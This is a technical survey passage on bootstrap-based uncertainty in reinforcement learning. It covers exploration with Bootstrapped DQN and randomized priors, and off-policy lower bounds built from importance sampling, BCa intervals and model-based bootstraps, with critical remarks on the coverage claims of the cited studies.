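After a single reward there is no deviation from the average, so the quantile is 0, just as in the failed example. The correction then does all the work. For a 95% bound and noise with tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's, it is

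2 log(8/0.05)/n ≈ 10/n,

where n is the number of rewards. It adds 10 to the bound after one reward and 0.1 after a hundred. The quantile shrinks more slowly, roughly as 2.2/√n for normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and overtakes the correction after about twenty rewards.

With the correction, the true mean lies above the bound at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. The proof requires the rewards to be independent and symmetric around their mean. Action B's rewards are not symmetric, because it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. For symmetric rewards, the loss of an algorithm that uses these bounds grows logarithmically, while the uncorrected version can lose a fixed amount per step indefinitely. In the same paper's simulation with rewards from a truncated normal distribution, the uncorrected bootstrap threshold was too low at sample sizes of ten or fewer.

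### Bootstrapped DQN

In bandit problems an action pays at once. When rewards come later, the agent needs a distribution over whole Q-functions. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built one from DQN (deep Q-network), a neural network that estimates the Q-function of the best policy. DQN stores transitions and learns from random batches of them. For each transition it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a learning target,

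r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the Q on the right comes from an older copy of the network. Ordinarily a DQN agent explores by taking a random action every now and then.

Bootstrapped DQN uses a network with K heads that share the early layers, and each head outputs its own Q-function.

1. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random.
2. At every step until the episode ends, it takes the action with the highest value according to that head.
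3. It stores each transition with K random flags, which determine the heads that may learn from it. Each flag is on with probability p.
4. Each head learns from its own flagged transitions, and takes the next-state value in the learning target from an older copy of itself.

With p = ½, each head learns from a different random half of the data, which plays the role of resampling.

Keeping the same head for a whole episode matters when a reward is many steps away. An agent that must move right twenty times in a row, but chooses between left and right at random, succeeds about once in a million attempts. Suppose one head overestimates the value of an unvisited state at the far end. Learning carries this overestimate back towards the start, one state at a time, because each state's learning target includes the head's own estimate for the next state. When the agent picks that head, it walks to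 the unvisited state and finds out what is there. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration. It works as long as some head overestimates the value of states just beyond the explored region, even if no head starts out with the correct policy.

"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tested the method on chains of states with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. The paper estimates that an agent exploring only by random deviations would need over 500,000 episodes on average to learn a chain of 30 states. Each algorithm was given 2,000 episodes, and only Bootstrapped DQN kept performing well as the chains grew longer. The same network failed when the agent picked a new head at every step or had the heads vote on each action.

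On 49 Atari games, a version with ten heads reached human-level scores 30% faster than DQN on average, though its best scores were about the same. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it collected the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward in 200 million. It learned little from this, and its best score was 100, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

The Atari agents did not resample their data. Osband and colleagues found that the results hardly depended on p, so they set p = 1 to save computation, and every head learned from every transition. They acknowledge that this is "not actually a traditional bootstrap at all". The heads differed because they started from different random weights, and the differences could grow because each head learned from its own next-state estimates. This may be enough in Atari games because they are deterministic, so seeing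 a transition twice gives no new information. With noisy rewards, all ten heads would fit the same noise, and their spread would not reflect the error they shared. In a regression test with noisy data, Osband and colleagues found resampling essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates.

### Random functions as a prior

Bootstrapped DQN can fail in the same way as the agent that gave up on action B. If every reward so far has been 0, a head can fit its data perfectly by predicting 0 for all states, whichever transitions it learned from. Random initial weights may keep the heads' predictions different for a while, but they aren't guaranteed to.

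*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) therefore adds a second network, with fixed random weights, to each member of the ensemble. The member's prediction is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel out the fixed one. Elsewhere nothing trains it to do so, and the members still disagree about states that the agent has not visited.

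They proved that the method is exact for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior. A single unknown number shows how it works. Suppose its prior distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation adds normal noise of variance 1. To make a replicate, one adds fresh noise to every observation, draws a number from the prior, and fits a correction to that number, with a penalty for large corrections. After n observations, the replicate equals

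(n × average of the noisy observations + prior draw)/(n + 1).

With no data, each replicate's estimate is a draw from the prior. The prior's weight shrinks as the number of observations, n, grows. Over many replicates, the estimates follow the exact posterior distribution, which has variance 1/(n + 1). No such proof exists for neural networks, and Osband and colleagues call the linear result a "sanity check".

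Their main test, later known as DeepSea, is a grid with N rows and N columns. At each step the agent moves down one row and either left or right. Moving right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time receives the reward of 1. Every other policy earns zero or less, so an agent that learns only from observed rewards will learn to avoid the right-hand side. With ensembles of 20, only the version with fixed random networks scaled to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, compared with 2ᴺ for random exploration. Penalizing the weights for moving away from their random starting values helped little, although it is equivalent to adding a fixed random function when the model is linear. In a task that required swinging a hanging pole upright, the ensemble with fixed random networks was the only method that ever earned a positive reward.

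Even an exact posterior does not guarantee coverage for a particular true value. In the example with a single number, suppose the true value is 3 and there is one observation. The 95% posterior interval then contains 3 in only 41% of repeated experiments, because the prior pulls the interval towards 0. If the true value is 0, coverage exceeds 99%. Coverage is 95% on average over true values drawn from the prior, but that average is of little use if the prior is a randomly initialized neural network that was not chosen to resemble real Q-functions.

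### Why each replicate needs its own learning target

In both versions of Bootstrapped DQN, each replicate computes its learning target from its own next-state estimate. Sharing one target across all replicates would be simpler, but it would remove much of the uncertainty that the ensemble is supposed to represent.

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, with no reward on the way, and γ is 0.8. Three replicates estimate the value of state 2 as 3, 4 and 5.

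| Learning target for state 1 | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate of state 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Shared average estimate of state 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

When each replicate has its own target, the replicates' disagreement about state 2 carries over to state 1, reduced only by the discount. With a shared target, all three converge to 3.2 at state 1, even if the agent knows little about state 2. An interval for state 1 would then have zero width, and an exploring agent would have no reason to explore state 2 from state 1. Resampling cannot restore the lost uncertainty, because every copy of the transition has the same target.

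Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a related result for methods that fit a normal distribution to an uncertain target. If the method minimizes squared error and treats the estimate and the target as independent, the best fit has zero variance, even when the target's distribution is exactly right.

One recent algorithm does use a shared target. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is meant to avoid actions with unpredictable returns. One version of the agent keeps a main table of Q-values and ten replicate tables. Each replicate learns from each transition with probability ½, but all ten use the same learning target, which comes from the main table. The agent uses the variance between the replicates to estimate the variance of the return, and subtracts a multiple of that estimate from an action's value.

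The replicates differ only because each skipped different transitions, so their spread leaves out uncertainty about the main table's next-state values. The spread also differs from the variance of the return, which for the can-collecting robot is 5.06 however many episodes it completes, while the uncertainty about its average return shrinks with every episode. Under the decreasing step sizes that Panda and colleagues assume in their convergence proof, replicates for a state and action that the agent keeps visiting would converge to the same value, so the estimated variance would go to zero.

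Their proof still holds because it requires only a bounded penalty, and they cap the penalty. In experiments, their methods, including one that does not use the bootstrap, reduced the variance of returns by up to 83%. The replicates probably disagree more where rewards are noisy, at least while the step size is large. This disagreement may be enough to steer the agent away from them, but it does not make the replicates' spread an accurate estimate of either kind of variance.

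### Ensembles in 2026

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether resampling needs a prior. Before each episode, the agent trains its network on a randomly weighted mixture of real and synthetic transitions, then follows the resulting Q-function throughout the episode. The synthetic transitions connect random states and have random rewards between 0 and 1, which makes unexplored states look promising. Since the agent draws a new mixture for every episode, it needs only one network.

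Vashishtha ran this algorithm on a 20 × 20 DeepSea grid, and the agent solved the task in all ten runs, after about 600 episodes on average. Bootstrapped DQN with randomized priors took about 5,200 episodes. Without the synthetic transitions, Vashishtha's agent used only reweighted real data and failed in all ten runs, even with 10,000 episodes.

But the successful agent did not follow the correct posterior. With 100,000 stored transitions, that posterior would give the synthetic data less than 0.01% of the total weight, and exploration would stop before the agent had found the reward. Vashishtha therefore measures the amount of evidence by the size of the TD errors, so transitions the network already predicts well count for almost nothing. This is a sensible way to keep an agent exploring, but it makes the width of the resulting distribution depend on an exploration rule rather than on how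 much data the agent has.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble to calculate a bonus for each action. They generate several random Q-functions f and, for each one, define the reward of a transition as

f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′).

With these rewards, f is exactly the value function that TD learning should find. The agent trains a second network to learn f and, since f is known, can compute that network's error at any state and action. The largest error in the ensemble becomes the bonus. This bonus tends to be high for actions the agent has never taken, whereas methods that add bonuses to observed rewards can raise an action's value only after the agent has tried it. On several standard exploration tasks, the method outperformed Bootstrapped DQN and two methods based on reward bonuses.

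Wahab and colleagues avoid the term "upper confidence bound" because it is not clear that their bonus gives a valid one. One reason for doubt is that the artificial rewards contain none of the noise in the real ones. In the example with actions A and B, each artificial reward would be a fixed number, which the network would learn equally fast for both actions. The bonus would therefore vanish as quickly for B, whose rewards vary, as for A, whose rewards are constant.

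The same difference between successive values of a random function causes trouble in ensembles with prior functions. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, point out that if g is the fixed random network, the trainable part in effect learns from the reward

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a).

The last two terms are unrelated to the task and act as noise that TD learning spreads from state to state. Diaz-Bone and colleagues developed DEVOTE, an algorithm that uses separate networks for expected reward and uncertainty. They also found that ensembles, with or without standard random priors, became overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. A smoother type of random function, whose variability the user can set, kept uncertainty high in those gaps.

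They checked the uncertainty estimates directly for a fixed policy in a simulated cart-and-pole task. Separating the networks made the estimates better at flagging unfamiliar states and more correlated with the actual error in the predicted value. For exploration, they changed the method again to pass the absolute size of the uncertainty from state to state instead of its signed value. The signed version preserves a full distribution over value functions, but DEVOTE uses the absolute version because it explored better.

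### Good exploration without known coverage

An agent can explore well with uncertainty estimates that are much too wide to be of much use as confidence intervals. Osband and colleagues expected Bootstrapped DQN to work as long as its heads were optimistic enough, or at least as spread out as the correct posterior. If the heads are too spread out, the agent wastes some episodes but can still find the best policy.

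None of the experiments with value functions in this section measured how often an interval contained the true value. They measured rewards, lost rewards, the number of states reached or the number of episodes needed to solve a task. The "coverage" that Diaz-Bone and colleagues report is the share of states that the agent reached. Their comparison with actual value errors comes closest, but the correlation would be the same if every uncertainty estimate were ten times smaller, and most of the intervals would then miss the true value. Only *Bootstrapping Upper Confidence Bound* checked its thresholds against the true quantile and proved a guarantee, but it did so for the average of independent rewards, which does not depend on later states.

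Reading a 95% interval off a typical ensemble would be difficult in any case, because it has too few heads. Even if ten heads were independent draws from the right distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest would contain only 82% of that distribution on average, and reaching 95% would take 39 heads.

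## Lower bounds for a policy that has not been run: resampling weighted returns and learned models

An exploring agent can tolerate a misplaced interval because it goes on to collect the data that would correct it. A company that wants to replace its current policy has to evaluate the new one before running it, using records that the old policy produced. It needs a lower bound that should exceed the new policy's true value in at most 5% of repeated experiments. The bound's error rate is the share of experiments in which it does exceed the true value. The upper end of the interval matters less for safety, because a policy that turns out better than predicted does no harm.

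### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights episodes from the behaviour policy so that their average estimates the value of the target policy. The weight of an episode with actions A₁ to A_T in states S₁ to S_T is

w = [π(A₁|S₁)/μ(A₁|S₁)] × … × [π(A_T|S_T)/μ(A_T|S_T)],

where π gives the target policy's action probabilities and μ the behaviour policy's. This is the probability of the whole episode under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's own probabilities appear in both and cancel, so nobody needs to know them. If the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would take, the weighted return (w times the return) has the target policy's value as its mean.

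Suppose the can-collecting robot has gone home on a low battery half the time and searched the other half, and its owner wants to know the value of the cautious policy of always going home. Episodes in which the robot went home have weight 1/0.5 = 2, and episodes in which it searched have weight 0, so half the episodes contribute nothing to the estimate.

When an episode has more than one decision, its return is weighted by the product of the decisions' ratios. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) collected 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. They allowed 20 decisions per episode and scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was 316, but one could in principle have exceeded a billion.

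### Bounds that hold at any sample size

A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. It holds for any sample size, but most such inequalities depend on the range of the observations. On the Mountain Car data, Hoeffding's inequality, the best known, gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a value that must lie between 0 and 1.

Thomas and colleagues got around the range by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound for the truncated mean is also a lower bound for the policy's value. With n episodes, truncated mean Ȳ and truncated standard deviation s, their bound is

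Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where δ is the allowed error rate. For δ = 0.05 this is Ȳ − 2.7s/√n − 8.6c/(n − 1). A bound based on the normal distribution would have 1.6 in place of 2.7 and no last term.

A threshold c of about 100 worked best on the Mountain Car data and gave a lower bound of 0.154. At that threshold, the last term lowers the bound by only about 0.009. With 500 episodes, the same threshold would make the last term 1.7, more than the largest possible value, so c would have to be much smaller and would cut off more of the mean. The proof also requires that weighted returns are never negative and that the threshold does not depend on the episodes used to compute the bound, conditions that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats. Thomas and colleagues chose c on a twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest.

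They also tried the bound on a simulator of website visitors, built from a large company's advertising data. The new policy earned 0.086 clicks per episode and the old one 0.0765. The lower bound did not exceed the old policy's value until 2 million episodes, when it reached 0.077.

### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

In a second paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) gave up the strict guarantee to get bounds that need less data. One was the usual bound from Student's t-distribution, which tends to be too low for weighted returns. This is because a sample overestimates the mean when it happens to contain several huge values, and those values also inflate the standard deviation, which lowers the bound.

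The other was Efron's 1987 bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, a percentile interval with adjusted quantiles. The procedure for a 95% lower bound is as follows.

1. Draw 2,000 resamples of the weighted returns and compute the mean of each.
2. Find the share of resampled means that lie below the original mean. Convert it to z₀, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. If the share is one half, z₀ is 0.
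3. Leave out each weighted return in turn, recompute the mean, and calculate the acceleration a from the skewness of these means. For a plain average, a is the sample's skewness divided by 6√n.
4. Instead of the 5% quantile of the resampled means, take the quantile at Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.645)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.645))), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

For 100 weighted returns with a skewness of 6, a = 0.1. If 54% of the resampled means lie below the original, z₀ is also 0.1, and step 4 gives the 11% quantile. This adjustment raises the lower bound, which is why BCa needs less data than the t-based bound when large values are rare.

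Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on 100,000 simulated samples from a gamma distribution, with sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. BCa had an error rate of about 5% throughout. The t-based bound's error rate started below that and approached it as the samples grew, and the concentration bound never failed. The gamma distribution has a far lighter upper tail than the weighted returns they had found in Mountain Car, although they described its tail as similar to that of weighted returns. The largest of 100,000 draws from the gamma distribution would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the Mountain Car data was more than 1,600 times the mean.

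The bounds were meant for deciding whether to adopt a new policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to search for a promising candidate, then adopts it only if the lower bound computed from the other four fifths exceeds a baseline, here the estimated value of the initial policy. The split is necessary because testing two candidates on the same data can double the error rate, and a search may consider thousands of candidates. In Mountain Car, the algorithm could adopt an improved policy with 900 episodes using the concentration bound, or with 400 when cross-validation kept the search from overfitting. With BCa, 50 episodes could be enough.

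The algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid world or the advertising simulator. These rates are well below the allowed 5%, but they do not measure how often the bounds were too high, because the algorithm can make this error only when a candidate is worse than the baseline. A search that mostly finds good candidates will therefore make few errors even with a poor bound.

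Repeated tests weaken the guarantee. The paper put the chance of at least one error in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The version used in most of the experiments also reused test episodes from earlier rounds, which violates the theory's assumptions. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) instead bootstraps the largest error over all candidate policies at once, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

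### When no recorded episode matches the new policy

The bootstrap can only resample weighted returns in the recorded data. For example, suppose a task has ten decisions, and at each one the target policy always takes a particular action that the behaviour policy takes half the time. Following the target policy always gives a return of 1. A recorded episode has weight 1024 if it matches the target policy, which happens with probability 1/1024, and weight 0 otherwise.

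With 500 episodes, there is a 61% chance that none matches. Every weighted return is then 0, so every resample has a mean of 0 and the percentile interval is [0, 0]. The BCa interval is undefined, because its acceleration is zero divided by zero. There is a 30% chance of exactly one match, in which case the estimate is 2.05 and the 95% percentile interval runs from 0 to 6.1. The two-sided percentile interval contains the true value in about 38% of repeated experiments.

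The lower bound alone has an error rate below 2%, but only because it is almost always 0, which makes it useless. Someone who looked only at error rates would miss this. If following the target policy gave a return of −1, perhaps because it ends in a crash, the same 61% of datasets would again give a lower bound of 0, which would be too high. Shifting returns so that the lowest possible one is 0 therefore matters, because missing episodes then make the estimate too low instead of too high.

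More data eventually solves the problem. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) constructs intervals for the variance of a policy's returns. It proves that the error of a percentile interval shrinks like n^(−1/2) when the weights are bounded, and notes that BCa typically improves this to n^(−1). The weights in the example are at most 1024, so the result applies. But a single weighted return has a standard deviation of 32, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 100,000 episodes. With 20 decisions instead of ten, it would take about 100 million.

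Medical records can be just as unfavourable. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of episodes when all weights are equal and 1 when a single episode has all the weight. In a registry of stroke patients, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found an effective sample size of 94 among 44,894 patients and a largest weight of nearly 10¹⁵. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 among 500 patients for a policy that picks treatments at random, because one patient had 99% of the total weight. A bootstrap of the weighted average would leave this patient out of 37% of its resamples.

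In hospitals, the behaviour policy is also usually unknown, so analysts must estimate its probabilities. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested the effect of estimating them in single-decision problems where no weight could exceed 50. Replacing the exact probabilities with estimates raised the share of settings in which importance sampling failed from 6% to between 37% and 63%. When the model of the behaviour policy was poor, ranking the settings by effective sample size put them in the wrong order of risk.

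### Two bootstraps that use a learned model

A model of the environment can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose that in the ten-decision example, each correct action earns 0.1 regardless of what came before. About 250 of the 500 episodes then contain the correct action at any given step, so a model can estimate all ten rewards well even if no single episode contains all ten correct actions. This works because the episodes pass through the same states. If one wrong action ruled out any reward, only about one episode could still earn a reward by the last decision, and a model would have hardly more useful data than importance sampling.

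Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, proposed two methods based on this idea. The model-based bootstrap has four steps.

1. Resample whole episodes with replacement.
2. Fit a model of the starting states and transitions to the resample.
3. Simulate the target policy in the model and average the returns.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 5% quantile of the averages as the lower bound.

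This method needs no importance weights, so it also works when the behaviour policy is unknown or the target policy always takes the same action in a given state. But any error in the model carries over to the estimate.

The weighted doubly robust bootstrap uses weights to correct the model. It resamples episodes in the same way, but the estimate from each resample is

average of v̂(S₀) + Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ [Rₜ + γv̂(Sₜ₊₁) − q̂(Sₜ, Aₜ)],

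where v̂ and q̂ are the target policy's value function and Q-function according to the model, and S₀ is the starting state. The states, actions and rewards in the brackets come from episode i. Its weight wᵢₜ is the product of the probability ratios up to step t, divided by the sum of these products over all episodes. The first term is the model's prediction, and the term in brackets is a TD error. If the model is right, the TD errors average to zero and the weights multiply only noise. If it is wrong, the weighted TD errors move the estimate towards the true value as the data grow.

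Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the variance but adds bias. With a single episode, the normalised weight is always 1, whatever the target policy, so small samples bias the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value. If the behaviour policy is better than the target policy, the lower bound may be too high. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is harmless when the bound is used only to decide whether to replace the behaviour policy, because the bound should still be below that policy's value.

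To save computation, they fitted one model to all the data and used it in every resample. The spread of the estimates therefore leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the model. The 2026 sepsis study acknowledges the same omission in its bootstrap intervals.

### How tight the bounds were

Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with BCa bounds from four kinds of importance sampling. In their version of Mountain Car, the behaviour policy chose among three actions at random, and the target policy took about 35 decisions to reach the goal. A weight could therefore be as large as 3³⁵, or 5 × 10¹⁶. They generated 400 datasets at each sample size, the smallest of which was two episodes, and found the true value by running the target policy a million times.

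The two methods gave nearly the same bound on average, and their bounds approached the true value with less data than importance sampling needed. Their error rates were far below 5% except at the smallest sample sizes. The rates were low partly because the model assumed that the car stays where it is after any action missing from the data. This assumption makes the target policy look worse than it is, and on small datasets it made the model-based bound looser than the best importance-sampling bound.

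In the second task, CliffWorld, an agent steers around cliffs towards a goal in a continuous state space. The behaviour policy is a noisier version of the target policy. Hanna and colleagues used 100 datasets at each size, with sizes up to about 2,000 episodes. The true dynamics were linear, and both methods again gave tight bounds from little data when they used a linear model.

Hanna and colleagues also fitted a model that could not represent the dynamics, with squares and cubes of the state variables but no linear terms. The model-based bound then settled well below the true value. The doubly robust bound was looser than the best importance-sampling bound until data was plentiful, so a bad model can be worse than none even when the weights correct for it. They judged that error rates in both tasks were consistent with the allowed 5%, but with 100 datasets, an observed rate near 5% has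 a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Their curves for the average bound also leave out the bounds that were above the true value.

### Why resampling does not reveal a wrong model

In CliffWorld, the wrong model happened to underestimate the policy, which made the bound loose but safe. An error in the other direction would have been dangerous. Suppose the true value is 4, but the best model in the chosen class predicts 5. Every resample leads to a model from the same class, so the resampled estimates scatter around 5 as well. Their spread shrinks as the data grow, and the lower bound rises towards 5:

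| Episodes | Standard error | Typical 95% lower bound | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 100% |

A reflected interval would not help, because it corrects for a difference between the resampled estimates and the original one, and here they all share the same error.

Hanna and colleagues therefore derived a limit on the error itself. If episodes have L steps and no reward exceeds r_max, the error of the model's estimate is at most

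2L r_max √(2 E[w log(p/p̂)]),

where p is the true probability of an episode under the target policy and p̂ is its probability in the model. The expectation is over episodes from the behaviour policy, and the weight w converts it into an average over the target policy's episodes. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Subtracting this limit from the bootstrap bound would allow for the model's error, but the result would be too low to use. If the largest possible return is 1 and the divergence is only 0.01, the limit is 0.28. Sharper versions of the inequalities in the proof would reduce it to 0.07. Because p is unknown, Hanna and colleagues replace the divergence with the model's prediction loss, which is above zero even for a perfect model if the environment is random. For a single fair coin flip, a perfect model's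 loss is 0.69, which makes the limit 2.4 times the largest possible return.

They advise checking the model's predictions on held-out episodes, weighted towards those that the target policy would produce. A large weighted error is a reason to use another method, but a small one is less reassuring when overlap is poor, because the check depends on the same extreme weights as importance sampling. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the interval itself, using real episodes to estimate and remove the bias of simulated ones. In tests ranging from inventory management to robotics and healthcare, its intervals contained the true values where earlier methods' intervals did not.

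### Later uses and tests

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving system that uses a BCa lower bound, computed from weighted returns, to decide whether to replace its current policy. In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) studied policies that learn from fixed data and change between tests. They computed percentile bounds with weighted importance sampling, a learned model and the doubly robust estimator, and had to estimate the behaviour policy from the data.

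In Mountain Car, each of ten rounds added 20 episodes for learning and used 280 new ones for the test. For one learning algorithm, the model-based and doubly robust bounds showed by the fourth round that the new policy was better than the old one, but the importance-sampling bound never showed this. The importance-sampling bound was off by 49 steps on average, compared with 8 for the model-based bound and 6 for the doubly robust bound. In a task with a swinging pendulum, the model-based bounds were the closest to the true values.

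Abdelwahed and colleagues report error rates of at most 5% in Mountain Car, except in two cases where the rate was slightly higher. They say the error rate is guaranteed to stay within 5%, which contradicts their own remark that the bootstrap has no guarantee for finite samples. The evidence is also limited, because each rate comes from 40 runs. A bound with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 22% chance of failing in two or fewer of those runs, which would meet the 5% limit.

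They then applied the method to the records of 19,418 patients with sepsis, where nobody knows the true value of a new treatment policy. Of the three bounds, only the doubly robust one eventually rose above the clinicians' results. The importance-sampling bound stayed below them, and the model failed to capture how patients' conditions change. There were too few patients to use new ones for each test, so all 20 tests used the same patients. With 20 tests at 5% each, Thomas's corrected limit on the chance of at least one error is 100%, so the doubly robust result is weak evidence that the learned policy is better.

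Intervals can also fail in problems with a single decision. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found that the coverage of bootstrap intervals fell as the underlying estimate's error grew, because the intervals were centred in the wrong place.

*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) pointed out that Hanna and colleagues had not shown when their model-based bootstrap is consistent. In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved consistency for a related method that estimates transition probabilities from counts in a finite set of states, so the model class always includes the true probabilities. The method requires the behaviour policy to reach every state and action that the target policy would visit. In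 a cliff-walking task with data from another policy, their 95% intervals still covered the true value only 72% of the time with 50 episodes, compared with 94% with 1,000.

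## Resampling transitions or whole episodes: two studies of fitted value estimates

A learned model can combine parts of different episodes, but this requires building the model and simulating the target policy in it. Fitted Q-evaluation also combines them, but by regression, without importance weights or knowledge of the behaviour policy. Two studies put bootstrap intervals around its estimates, one from 2020 that resamples single transitions and one from 2021 that resamples whole episodes. The 2021 study argues that resampling transitions gives the wrong distribution of errors.

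### Fitted Q-evaluation

Suppose every episode lasts H steps. Fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from the last step.

1. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts. Fit a function that predicts the reward from the state and action, using every recorded transition.
2. With two steps left, compute a regression target for every transition. This is its reward plus the value that the first function gives to the next state, averaged over the actions the target policy would take there. Fit a second function to these targets.
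3. Continue in the same way until H steps are left.
4. Average the last function over the starting states and the target policy's first actions.

As an example, four searches by the can-collecting robot on a full battery found 1, 2, 2 and 3 cans. The battery was still full after the first two searches and low after the other two. Going home on a low battery always earned 1. If the function is a table, each regression averages the targets for each state and action. For the cautious policy without discounting, a full battery is worth 2 with one step left, and a low battery is worth 1. With two steps left, the targets for the four searches are 1 + 2, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, so a full battery is worth 3.5. With three steps left, it is worth 4.25.

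For discounted tasks without a fixed end, the method repeats the regression until the estimates stop changing. If the values are stored in a table, the result equals the policy's value in a model whose probabilities are estimated from counts. This estimate is usually biased because value depends nonlinearly on those probabilities. Both studies therefore use reflected intervals, which correct for bias.

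### Resampling single transitions

*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Ilya Kostrikov and Ofir Nachum, treats the data as n records, each with a starting state and one transition, and resamples them individually. If the records are independent, rewards are bounded and overlap is sufficient, the error in coverage shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2).

This guarantee is of little use for small datasets, where the resampled estimates vary too little. With only one record, all resamples are identical and the interval is a single point. Kostrikov and Nachum measured the problem in Frozen Lake, a small grid world with random movement. The behaviour policy was the target policy with some random actions added, which lowered its value from about 0.0007 to 0.0002. Across 200 datasets of each size, coverage was far too low with fewer than 50 episodes and approached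 the nominal level as the datasets grew.

Their remedy is to add noise to the rewards. For every record, they add one copy with a higher reward and one with a lower reward, then resample from the enlarged set. The copies differ from the original by a quarter of the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which raises the overall variance by only 4%. But most moves in Frozen Lake earn nothing, so the noise creates variation where the original rewards had none. Coverage in small datasets rose to slightly above the nominal level. The theory is of little use in choosing the amount of noise, because at the discount factor they used, 0.999, the amount it gives as sufficient is more than 1,200 times the largest possible reward.

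### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the robot's owner wants to evaluate the reckless policy, which always searches, but the records contain no search on a low battery. The software must use a default value for that action, such as the initial entry in a table or a neural network's extrapolation. With a default of 0, a discount factor of 0.8 and plenty of other data, the estimate of V(full) is 3.33, while the true value is 2.78. Every resample lacks the same action and uses the same default, so the interval narrows around 3.33 as the data grow, whether one resamples transitions or episodes.

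A single search on a low battery can be just as misleading. If it finds 2 cans and the battery stays low, then according to the data the robot can keep doing this forever, and the estimate of V(full) rises to 10. About 37% of resamples omit this search, which brings the estimate back to 3.33, so the reflected interval runs from 10 to 16.7. If the battery dies instead, the estimate is 1.33 and the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.33. Neither interval contains the true value.

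Such jumps violate the smoothness that Efron's argument requires. Kostrikov and Nachum therefore assume that every state-action pair the target policy can visit has probability greater than some fixed ε under the data distribution. With finitely many states and actions, this only means that each of these pairs has nonzero probability. With continuous states, the assumption almost never holds, since at most 1/ε pairs can each have probability greater than ε.

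They also considered a weaker assumption, which limits only how much more often each state and action occur under the target policy than in the data. Smoothness can fail under this assumption, even when the data come from the target policy itself. Their counterexample has infinitely many states, each rarer than the last. This rules out their method of proof but doesn't show that the bootstrap fails, because no general necessary condition for its validity is known.

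They handle poor overlap by mixing the estimates with a fixed prior guess. If a state and action make up a fraction d of the data, the observed rewards and transitions get weight d/(d + κ) and the guess gets the rest, where κ is a positive setting. The estimate then changes smoothly as d falls to zero, and the bootstrap is valid without any overlap, but only for the value in the mixed environment, not the real one. For the robot's missing action, that value still depends entirely on the guess, and more data will not help unless they include the action.

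With neural networks, Kostrikov and Nachum used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for the same purpose. They tested it on three simulated robots: Reacher, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Without the penalty, some intervals were so far off that they fell outside the plots. With only ten episodes, coverage dropped unless they added noise to the rewards, and the noise sometimes widened the intervals. In HalfCheetah, some heavily regularized estimates were so biased that the interval missed the true value. An ensemble trained on all the data without resampling, much like the Atari version of Bootstrapped DQN, also gave poor intervals.

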